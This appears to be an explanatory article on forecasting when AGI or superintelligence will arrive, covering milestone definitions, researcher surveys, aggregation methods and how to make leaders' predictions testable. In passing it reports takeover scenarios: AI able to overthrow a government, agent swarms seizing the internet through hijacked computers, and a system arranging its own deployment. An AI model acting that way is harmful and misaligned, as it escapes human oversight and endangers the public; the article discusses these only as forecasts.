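# Forecasting when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, and measuring its effect on scientific discovery

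## What is being forecast and how forecasts are stated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Estimates of when either will arrive come from surveys of AI researchers, websites where many people post and update probabilities, models that project trends in computing power or test scores, and the heads of AI companies. Researchers also study the related question of whether AI is speeding up scientific discovery, and how to tell.

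Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that prediction markets and computing-power models centred on the 2030s, while a large 2023 survey of AI researchers pointed to 2047. Some company leaders expected AGI within one to four years. Some of the difference is real disagreement, as people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. But much of the difference is avoidable, because it comes from people forecasting different events under the same name or quoting different statistics from the same forecast.

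### The milestones

AGI is the most loosely defined of the terms. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording they report from OpenAI's charter. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* puts a plausible threshold at most economically useful *cognitive* work, so a system would not need to do plumbing or nursing care to qualify. In 2025, a group around the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks instead split intelligence into ten domains and scored AI systems with tests borrowed from human psychology. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 received an AGI score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps.

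The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) almost entirely avoids the term "AGI" and defines narrower milestones instead. The table lists those milestones alongside AGI and two terms from surveys, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Range of work |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Code so well that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Software engineering |
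| Superhuman AI researcher | Automate AI research and development fully, making all human researchers obsolete | AI research |
| AGI | Match or exceed people (exact wording varies) | Most cognitive work |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or exceed top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | All occupations, manual ones included |
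| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | All tasks, manual ones included |
| Superintelligence | Do much better than the best humans | Virtually all cognitive tasks |

The order of the milestones is only rough, because they differ both in how good the AI has to be and in how much of human work it has to cover. An AGI that matched ordinary professionals at most desk jobs might still be worse than the best scientists at choosing experiments, so it could arrive before the superhuman AI researcher. A superintelligence without robots to control would not yet meet the survey definitions, though it would presumably be good at designing robots.

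The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places the automated coder milestone at the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a weaker milestone than it sounds, because a company could reach it while its engineers were still useful enough to keep. The superhuman AI researcher must also have research taste, the field's term for skill at setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the AI Futures Project's working test, its taste must equal that of a research staff in which everyone is as good as the single best researcher. It must achieve this with 1% of the company's computing power and also qualify as an automated coder.

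To count as top-expert-dominating AI, a system must be able to automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though it need not do them all at once. The test assumes that the system is introduced into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

Superintelligence has the strangest test. The system must be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. To make "twice as far" mean something, the AI Futures Project measures ability in standard deviations from the median, within an imaginary population large enough to contain any level of skill. Writing *s* for that distance, the condition is

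*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median)]

If the best human is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 9 above it. No real population contains anyone near that level, so no exam could measure it. Although the definition is exact, nobody could directly check whether an AI meets it.

The two survey terms come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Both definitions exclude tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Full automation of labour therefore means that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone has lost a job. Grace and colleagues point out that HLMI should either imply full automation or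 mean that it is close, yet their respondents' 50% dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. Wording may explain much of this gap.

Specialists also get these definitions wrong. Sarma and colleagues, who disclose that language models did the main drafting of their review, say that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, which the survey's text contradicts. In places they also define HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a definition from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. That is a far lower bar than the one used for the 2047 date, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

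### Capability, deployment and social transformation

All the milestones above concern what AI can do, which Sarma and colleagues separate from two later events. *Capability* arrives when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when people have built the ability into widely used products and ways of working. *Social transformation* starts when AI measurably and significantly affects productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance of power between states.

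Computer scientists mostly forecast when AI will reach a given level of capability, while economists mostly forecast when it will transform the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

There is also no standard delay for converting one date into another. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity across manufacturing took two to four decades to rise. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch, because software spreads over computers that people already own. A company might also hold back a finished system for legal or strategic reasons, or a sufficiently capable system might help arrange its own deployment. Sarma and colleagues give both the electrical precedent and the reasons to doubt it, and they advise planners not to assume that past delays will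 recur.

The stage that matters depends on the forecast's purpose. A dangerous ability can do harm before it is widely used, so safety measures have to be timed to when AI gains the ability. A ministry planning schools or unemployment insurance can watch the labour market and will usually have longer to react.

### The parts of a usable forecast

A usable forecast of AGI or superintelligence is a probability distribution that gives, for each year, the chance that it will have arrived by then. The *median* is the year when that chance reaches 50%. A forecast such as "AGI by 2030" omits most of what a reader needs, including how sure the forecaster is.

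Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied years; the other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied probabilities. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Their forecast of 2047 is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the median respondent's answer.

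Forecasting sites usually show a range around the median. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a community median of April 2030, with the middle half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038 and 1.7% of the probability after 2199. Like most AGI forecasts, it stretches further after the median than before it, because the event cannot happen earlier than the present but could happen arbitrarily late. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a forecast with an even longer tail, with a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

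In a lopsided distribution, the median and the most likely year (the *mode*) differ. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over the decades after. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50% (20, 35, 45, 55). Both years describe the same belief, and the forecaster still thinks it 80% likely that 2027 is wrong. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the scenario *AI 2027*, 2027 was their most likely year and their medians ran from 2028 to 2035. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several newspapers had later treated 2027 as a central estimate and reported a delay.

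Modellers sometimes report a date that looks like a median forecast but comes from running the model once with every input set to its median value. The AI Futures Project warns that this date can differ significantly from the median of many runs with varied inputs.

Forecasts also differ in the conditions attached to them. The HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", while the question on full automation of labour did not. Until 2026 the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and its forecasters had made different assumptions about this. It now makes its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. This is a reasonable choice, but the resulting dates are not predictions of what will happen. Someone who accepts all the technical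 assumptions but thinks a deliberate slowdown has a real chance should expect the milestones later than those dates.

Last come the *resolution criteria*, the written rule that decides whether a forecast came true. Metaculus has an easier and a harder AGI question, and the rules for both are very concrete. For the easier one, as *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* sets out, the requirements include:

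- a score of at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge on which people also score 90% or more;
- a result at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than the equivalent of 100 hours of human play.

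The harder question requires a single unified system to reliably pass, among other things, a two-hour Turing test in which judges exchange text, images and audio files with it and try to identify it as a machine. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies that rule, so forecasts on the two sites concern the same event.

Rules like these settle arguments, but a system could pass a test such as mapping every room of an old video game and still be no use in an office. Sarma and colleagues add that a checkable target is generally narrower and so easier to reach, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The AI Futures Project's milestones are closer to what people care about but harder to check. No company will actually have to choose between its engineers and its AI, so someone will have to judge what it would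 have chosen. Companies' own forecasts often have no rule for checking them. Much of the work in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is restating Anthropic's prediction precisely enough for events to prove it true or false.

### Why forecasts of AGI and measures of science belong together

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. His *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) sets the threshold at AI systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement. This influential definition, called PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), does not refer to general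 intelligence. One system or a collection of them can meet it, whereas the Metaculus rule requires a single system.

Karnofsky argued that people limit the pace of innovation. Computers already help, but people still have to do some of the steps, and the number of people grows slowly. If AI could do every step, more ideas would lead to more and better AI systems, which would have more ideas. The systems could copy themselves and run at different speeds. He expected explosive scientific progress to follow, even if the systems were no better than humans at making more of themselves.

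On this view, faster science is part of what the forecaster is predicting, so it can be checked. Karnofsky's threshold specifies which activities AI must take over, but not how much faster science must then go. The explosion is a further prediction that could fail by itself, since AI might take over every human step and still have to wait for cells to grow and telescopes to be built. The three stages also matter for this check, because a lack of speedup this year is only weak evidence against a capability that laboratories have barely begun to use. If science had still not sped up after such systems had been in wide use for ten years, that would be strong evidence against Karnofsky's prediction.

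Any effect should appear first in AI research, because it is done mostly on computers. The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher are much the same idea as Karnofsky's, limited to this one science. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 should therefore expect AI research to be speeding up sharply already, with other fields soon to follow. If they expect it in 2060 instead, they can accept that AI is a very good research tool, but should expect the steps that still need people to limit the overall pace for a long time.

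## Asking experts and forecasters

The most direct way to estimate when these milestones will arrive is to ask people who know the field. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of such surveys. It surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues and received 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The questions stayed almost identical, so the three surveys can be compared.

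Grace and colleagues report that the year by which survey respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving barely changed over six years, from 2061 in the first survey to 2060 in the second. In the next survey, a year later and after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. Over the same year, the 50% date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 such questions in common, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 of them moving later. Respondents already expected most of the tasks within a decade, so these dates had less room to move earlier. Even so, the 13-year drop for HLMI seems to reflect a change of mood about AI in general more than many revised judgements about what it can do.

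AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, with 1,580 respondents. The full title of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2047 date therefore reflects opinion in late 2023, and the same community would probably give an earlier date now.

### From answers to a date

The 2023 survey did not show respondents a curve or ask them to approve the date 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers to see how much of the result came from the respondents and how much from the processing. The table gives the median answer to each question, with the range covering the middle 70% of answers in brackets. The first three rows show the fixed-probability half of the survey, and the last three show the fixed-period half.

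| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until it is 10% likely | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| Years until it is 50% likely | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until it is 90% likely | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0 to 50%) | 0% (0 to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4 to 75%) | 2% (0 to 30%) |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% (10 to 95%) | 10% (0 to 60%) |

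Researchers' forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depend heavily on how the question is phrased. Those asked when HLMI would be 50% likely typically answered 20 years. Those asked for its chance within a given number of years typically answered 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. When Grace and colleagues pooled each group's answers separately, the 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second, or roughly 2040 and 2057. They do not know which phrasing gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight both equally, which gives the published date of 2047.

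The gamma curves that Grace and colleagues fitted also distort respondents' forecasts somewhat. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's three points exactly but usually misses the third, sometimes badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski's informal check suggested that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. However, the pooled result hardly changed when he used curves that match all three points.

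Pooling matters far more. Averaging the curves, as Grace and colleagues did, means taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year *t*:

*P*(*t*) = [*P*₁(*t*) + *P*₂(*t*) + … + *P*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

Adamczewski uses the median probability for each year instead. For example, three experts might put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 2%, 5% and 80%, and by 2100 at 10%, 95% and 99%. The mean would then rise from 29% to 68% between those years, while the median would rise from 5% to 95%. Adamczewski found that the median starts lower than the mean and ends higher for every milestone he compared.

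Neither the mean nor the median is clearly better. A minority with extreme views can move the mean date a long way. On full automation, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so a mean between them describes a view that few respondents hold. But the median ignores how far the minority is from everyone else. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly for mathematical convenience.

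Other methods fail on these data. Averaging the years does not work because a few people entered enormous numbers, so the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation is about 784,000 years. Another common method is to multiply the odds from all *n* respondents together and take the *n*th root, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, this method gives 3.2%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, it gives 1.0%, while the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to about 5%. But many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the whole product zero.

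Adamczewski's most consequential choice was to treat HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question and pool the answers with equal weight. The next table compares the result with the original method. (He lists 2110 as the median for full automation, where the published figure is 2116.)

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
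| Full automation only, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Blending the two definitions moves the 50% date from the familiar 2047 to 2073, using the same survey answers. A critic could object that 2073 isn't the date of any particular event. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already blend two versions of each question that produce very different dates, so they can't object to blending itself. That seems right, but it is a better reason to distrust any single date than to prefer 2073.

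He recommends instead reporting two points on the curve, 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, along with the spread of opinion. For 2048, the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. The researchers seem not to realise how widely their views differ. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

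### The 69-year gap

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the answers more than any other difference in wording, moving the 50% date from 2047 to 2116. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expected people to have machines that did everything better and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Probably almost none did. Grace and colleagues generally gave different versions of a question to different random groups, so the contradictory answers mostly came from different people.

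The preceding questions may explain some of the gap. Respondents in the full automation group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, most often computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), jobs in the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the phrase "every task".

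People may also have read the two questions differently. After testing the questions, Grace and colleagues thought some readers might include physical work when thinking of occupations but not tasks. Others might take automation to mean that employers have actually replaced the workers, even though the instructions say otherwise. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. This difference could explain part of the gap, but respondents would have to think a serious disruption very likely for it to add anything like 69 years.

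The surveys changed all these features at once, so they cannot show how much each one contributes to the gap. The gap was more than 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so it was not a fluke of one sample. Articles rarely mention it. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the date for full automation.

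### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, surveys the same people every month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and 60 "superforecasters", named for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. About 1,400 members of the public also answer the surveys. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the surveys are meant to find out what people think and why.

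This design addresses two weaknesses of the AI Impacts surveys. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting, so it helps to ask skilled forecasters the same questions. Having the same people answer twice also rules out a change in respondents as the cause of a change in the results.

The panel's AGI dates come from its eighth wave, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They also gave the year in which they would expect this, if it happened at all. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must meet two conditions:

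- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is demanding. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would not meet it if it could not also outperform nearly all air traffic controllers, for example. A footnote in the institute's article describes the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The forecast is best quoted with the full definition.

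The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it does, experts put the chance of agreement at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 under the same assumption.

The institute's heading for this result has experts expecting AGI "by 2050", which leaves out the condition. The overall chance for any year is the chance that AGI arrives this century, multiplied by the chance that it arrives by that year if it does:

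- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median falls near 2057. The same correction would put the superforecasters' median in the mid-2050s if their answers were spread out similarly.

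The result is approximate because it multiplies medians, which can give a different answer from multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving this century. If it does arrive this century, they give it a 30%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The third expert holds the reasonable view that current methods will either succeed soon or not at all. Multiplying the medians gives 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. But the experts' overall chances for 2050 are about 29%, 40% and 27%, so the correct median is about 29%.

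All these dates are also predictions of when a panel will vote that an AI meets the definition. Someone has to judge whether an AI would pass, because nobody is going to test it on 90% of the work in every office occupation. But the vote could come well after such an AI exists, because a system wouldn't count if a company kept it for internal use or sold it at ten times the cost of a human worker. Panellists could also vote too early by applying the definition loosely.

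In the same wave, the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI would affect society by 2040. The question used the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 ("century"), agriculture is a 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans is a 10 ("epoch"). Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual answers changed more than the averages did, with 15% of participants going up by more than one point and 11% going down by more than one.

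Experts now give a combined 35% chance to levels 9 and 10 by 2040, even though answers to the AGI question imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference arises because the first figure is a mean and the second is built from medians, so a minority with high expectations has more influence on the first. Some experts may also think AI could matter as much as agriculture without matching strong professionals in every occupation.

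The next two waves were about consequences. Wave 9, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. Wave 10, held from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered health, wealth and happiness. It produced no new AGI date, but it did include forecasts of economic growth. According to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert thought that if AI progress by 2030 were rapid, advanced economies would be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with an average of about 2% over the past two decades. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance to growth of at least 10%. These effects are large, but most of the panel does not expect the kind of explosive growth that Karnofsky described.

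### What the 23% for "rapid progress" meant

The institute at first misreported one of the panel's best-known figures. In 2025 it gave panellists three scenarios for AI in 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match for what had happened. The average answer was 23%, which the institute announced as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

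The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argued that these questions have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. Imagine a panellist who thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, this panellist expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it does not, 15% will choose it anyway, because they are easily impressed or because no scenario fits well. The expected share is

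0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%

This person would answer about 22% despite giving rapid progress only a 10% chance. An answer can also be too low. Someone who gives rapid progress a 40% chance, but expects only half the panel to recognise it if it happens and nobody to choose it otherwise, would answer 20%. The 23% figure therefore cannot be converted into a probability without knowing what panellists expected of one another. The post's author also thought that many panellists had probably misread the long, complicated question.

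The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording, and its *Introducing LEAP* now gives 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The institute defended asking questions that it can score later, and said that the problem did not affect its main findings. It could also have asked for a plain probability, as the critic recommended, although someone would have to decide whether a forecast of "rapid progress" came true. Its 2026 AGI question avoids the mistake because panellists gave the probability that a majority would agree, not the percentage who would, so the 80% is a probability, though of the outcome of a vote.

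### Who chooses to answer

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise their answer at any time. In February 2026 the site's forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033, about three years later than their median in early 2025. The figure can change daily, so anyone who quotes it should give the date they looked it up. The forecasters also choose to take part in their spare time, and there is no list of invited people to compare them with.

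The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a 2025 survey of volunteers who predicted that year's AI progress. Their median date for HLMI, defined as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, was 2030. That definition demands more ability than LEAP's, which allows the AI to fail at 10% of the tasks in each occupation, yet the volunteers' date is 20 years earlier than the LEAP experts' conditional median. LEAP's requirements on price, commercial availability and a majority vote explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Self-selection may explain much of the rest, because people who expect AI to change everything soon have more reason to fill in a survey about it.

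AI Impacts can check for bias in who responds to its survey because it has a list of the people it invited. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who were not worried about AI might have ignored the invitation. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may instead attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

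In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replied to the first objection. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid participants, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce the survey's results on risk, but weaker evidence about the arrival dates.

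The best evidence on whether nonresponse skewed the dates comes from where researchers studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and they were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Correcting for this would make the date slightly earlier. Even if half of all the invited researchers had studied in Asia, they would have given about 42% of the answers instead of 50%, and 8% of an 11-year difference is less than one year. Biases that AI Impacts could not measure might be larger, but the measured bias is far smaller than the 17-year difference that comes from reversing the question.

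Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but university researchers were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased systems, or they may be more hopeful because they chose to work on building AI. Twenty-five interviews are too few to separate these explanations.

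Short-term accuracy does not yet show which group to trust on AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that volunteers who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* did conclude that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on a hard programming test, which might favour the people with earlier dates.

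## Reading predictions by company leaders and well-known researchers

Survey respondents all answer the same question, so researchers can at least average their answers. Individual predictions mostly come from interviews, essays and podcasts, where the forecaster chooses the event, the date and how much to hedge. Some of these forecasters run the companies that would build AGI or superintelligence, so their predictions deserve attention, but comparing or checking them takes some work.

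### Making a remark testable

The work has five steps, and it is best to finish them before the deadline arrives:

1. Find the original words and their date. In Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, an article from 2025, Elon Musk expects AI to be more intelligent than any single human "by the end of this year". Someone who came across it in 2026 could easily get the year wrong.
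2. Find the speaker's definition of the event. If there isn't one, note that, and don't supply the usual one.
3. Find the probability. The title of Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview with a leading AI safety researcher, warns that "we could be 12 months away" from AI that can overthrow the government. In the interview Christiano puts the chance at about one in three, so he thinks it twice as likely not to happen in that time.
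4. Find the conditions. Many predictions assume that nobody slows AI development down.
5. Write down what would count as failure, and who would decide.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, adding that the company might "totally fail" to reach it. Few company statements give a more precise deadline, but the goal itself is less clearly defined. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a system that could carry out larger research projects by itself, which is well short of the superhuman AI researcher milestone. OpenAI gave no probability of success, and the goal doesn't imply one, since a manager can sensibly set a target that has only a 40% chance of being met. OpenAI also gave no conditions, though Altman now wants limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Such limits could delay the automated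 researcher even if it were technically achievable by the deadline.

A testable version might read: "By 31 March 2028, an OpenAI system will take on ten research questions that would each occupy the company's staff for at least three months. It will have a computing budget but no human help, and outside researchers will rate its results as good as the staff's in at least five cases." The numbers are invented, and OpenAI might object to any of them, but the test settles cases that the original wording leaves open. A system that did brilliant work on all ten questions but needed a person to rescue it every week would fail this test, whereas under the original wording OpenAI could call it a success and critics could call it a failure.

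The *State of AI Report*, an annual industry review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The same five steps provide very little information about this prediction. It could mean that AGI arrives during 2027 or at any time before the year ends, and it comes with no probability or conditions. The missing definition is the biggest problem, because a sensible person could think AI quite likely to meet Metaculus' easier rule by the end of 2027 and almost certain not to reach HLMI by then. A reader could pick one of these definitions and test it, but that would be a different prediction from Benaich's. "AGI 2027" cannot be proved wrong as it stands, so nobody should count it as a success later.

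### Where prominent people stand

The table gives a recent position, with its date, for each of ten people whom journalists often quote. Some of the remarks are more than a year older than others.

| Person | Date of remark | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | December 2026 | "The singularity" | Humanity is on its "eve" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Possibly within one to two years, possibly much later |
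| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI, with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | January 2026 | AI smarter than any person | By the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Geoffrey Hinton | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Closer than expected |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI much better than humans at almost everything | One-in-three chance within a year, if nobody slows down |
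| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Yann LeCun | March 2025 | Human-level AI from scaling up language models alone | Never, and certainly not within two years |
| Gary Marcus | December 2024 | AI that can do eight of ten listed tasks | Not by the end of 2027 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AI agents that can do an employee's job | About a decade |

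Only Christiano's entry includes a probability, although Musk has previously given a "100%" chance that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030.

Hassabis is the easiest of the company leaders to follow over time. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* reports Hassabis's latest forecast, and a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), traces the earlier ones. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years. Two months later he said three to five years, give or take one, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three. Forecasts given as a number of years get shorter partly because time passes, so it helps to convert them into calendar dates. The second forecast pointed to mid-2029 to mid-2031, and the third points to late 2028 to late 2029. The near end has moved about eight months earlier and the far end about twenty, a real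 change but a smaller one than the headlines suggest.

Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test", in which an AI is trained only on what physicists knew before Einstein and passes if it discovers relativity. The test is concrete, but nearly all of Einstein's colleagues failed to discover relativity too, so an AI could fail the test and still match ordinary people at everything else.

Amodei's forecasts show why wording matters as much as dates. In January 2025 he said that "by 2026 or 2027" there will be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". A year later, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that powerful AI could be one to two years away but might take considerably longer. The two date ranges overlap, but the change from "will" to "could" shows that he had become less committed.

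His newer warnings concern a narrower event. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Amodei argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and that companies must slow down. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Because this warning is about what agents could do, the absence of such an attack in 2027 would not refute it. Testing it would require running the agents on a closed copy of a large network. His prediction that the damage would then grow is conditional on a lack of safeguards, so it might never be tested if companies took his advice.

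Altman's recent remarks are much harder to check. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports his "eve of the singularity" comment from a podcast and points out that the singularity has no agreed threshold. Altman also predicted nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. Anyone could check whether these exist, but he gave no dates, so the predictions could always come true later. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he has also said that OpenAI's next models will be smarter than anything else people know to exist. This prediction has a rough date, the next release, but no measure of smartness. His easiest forecast to check is from early 2025, when he told Bloomberg that AGI would "probably get developed" before Donald Trump's presidential term ends in January 2029.

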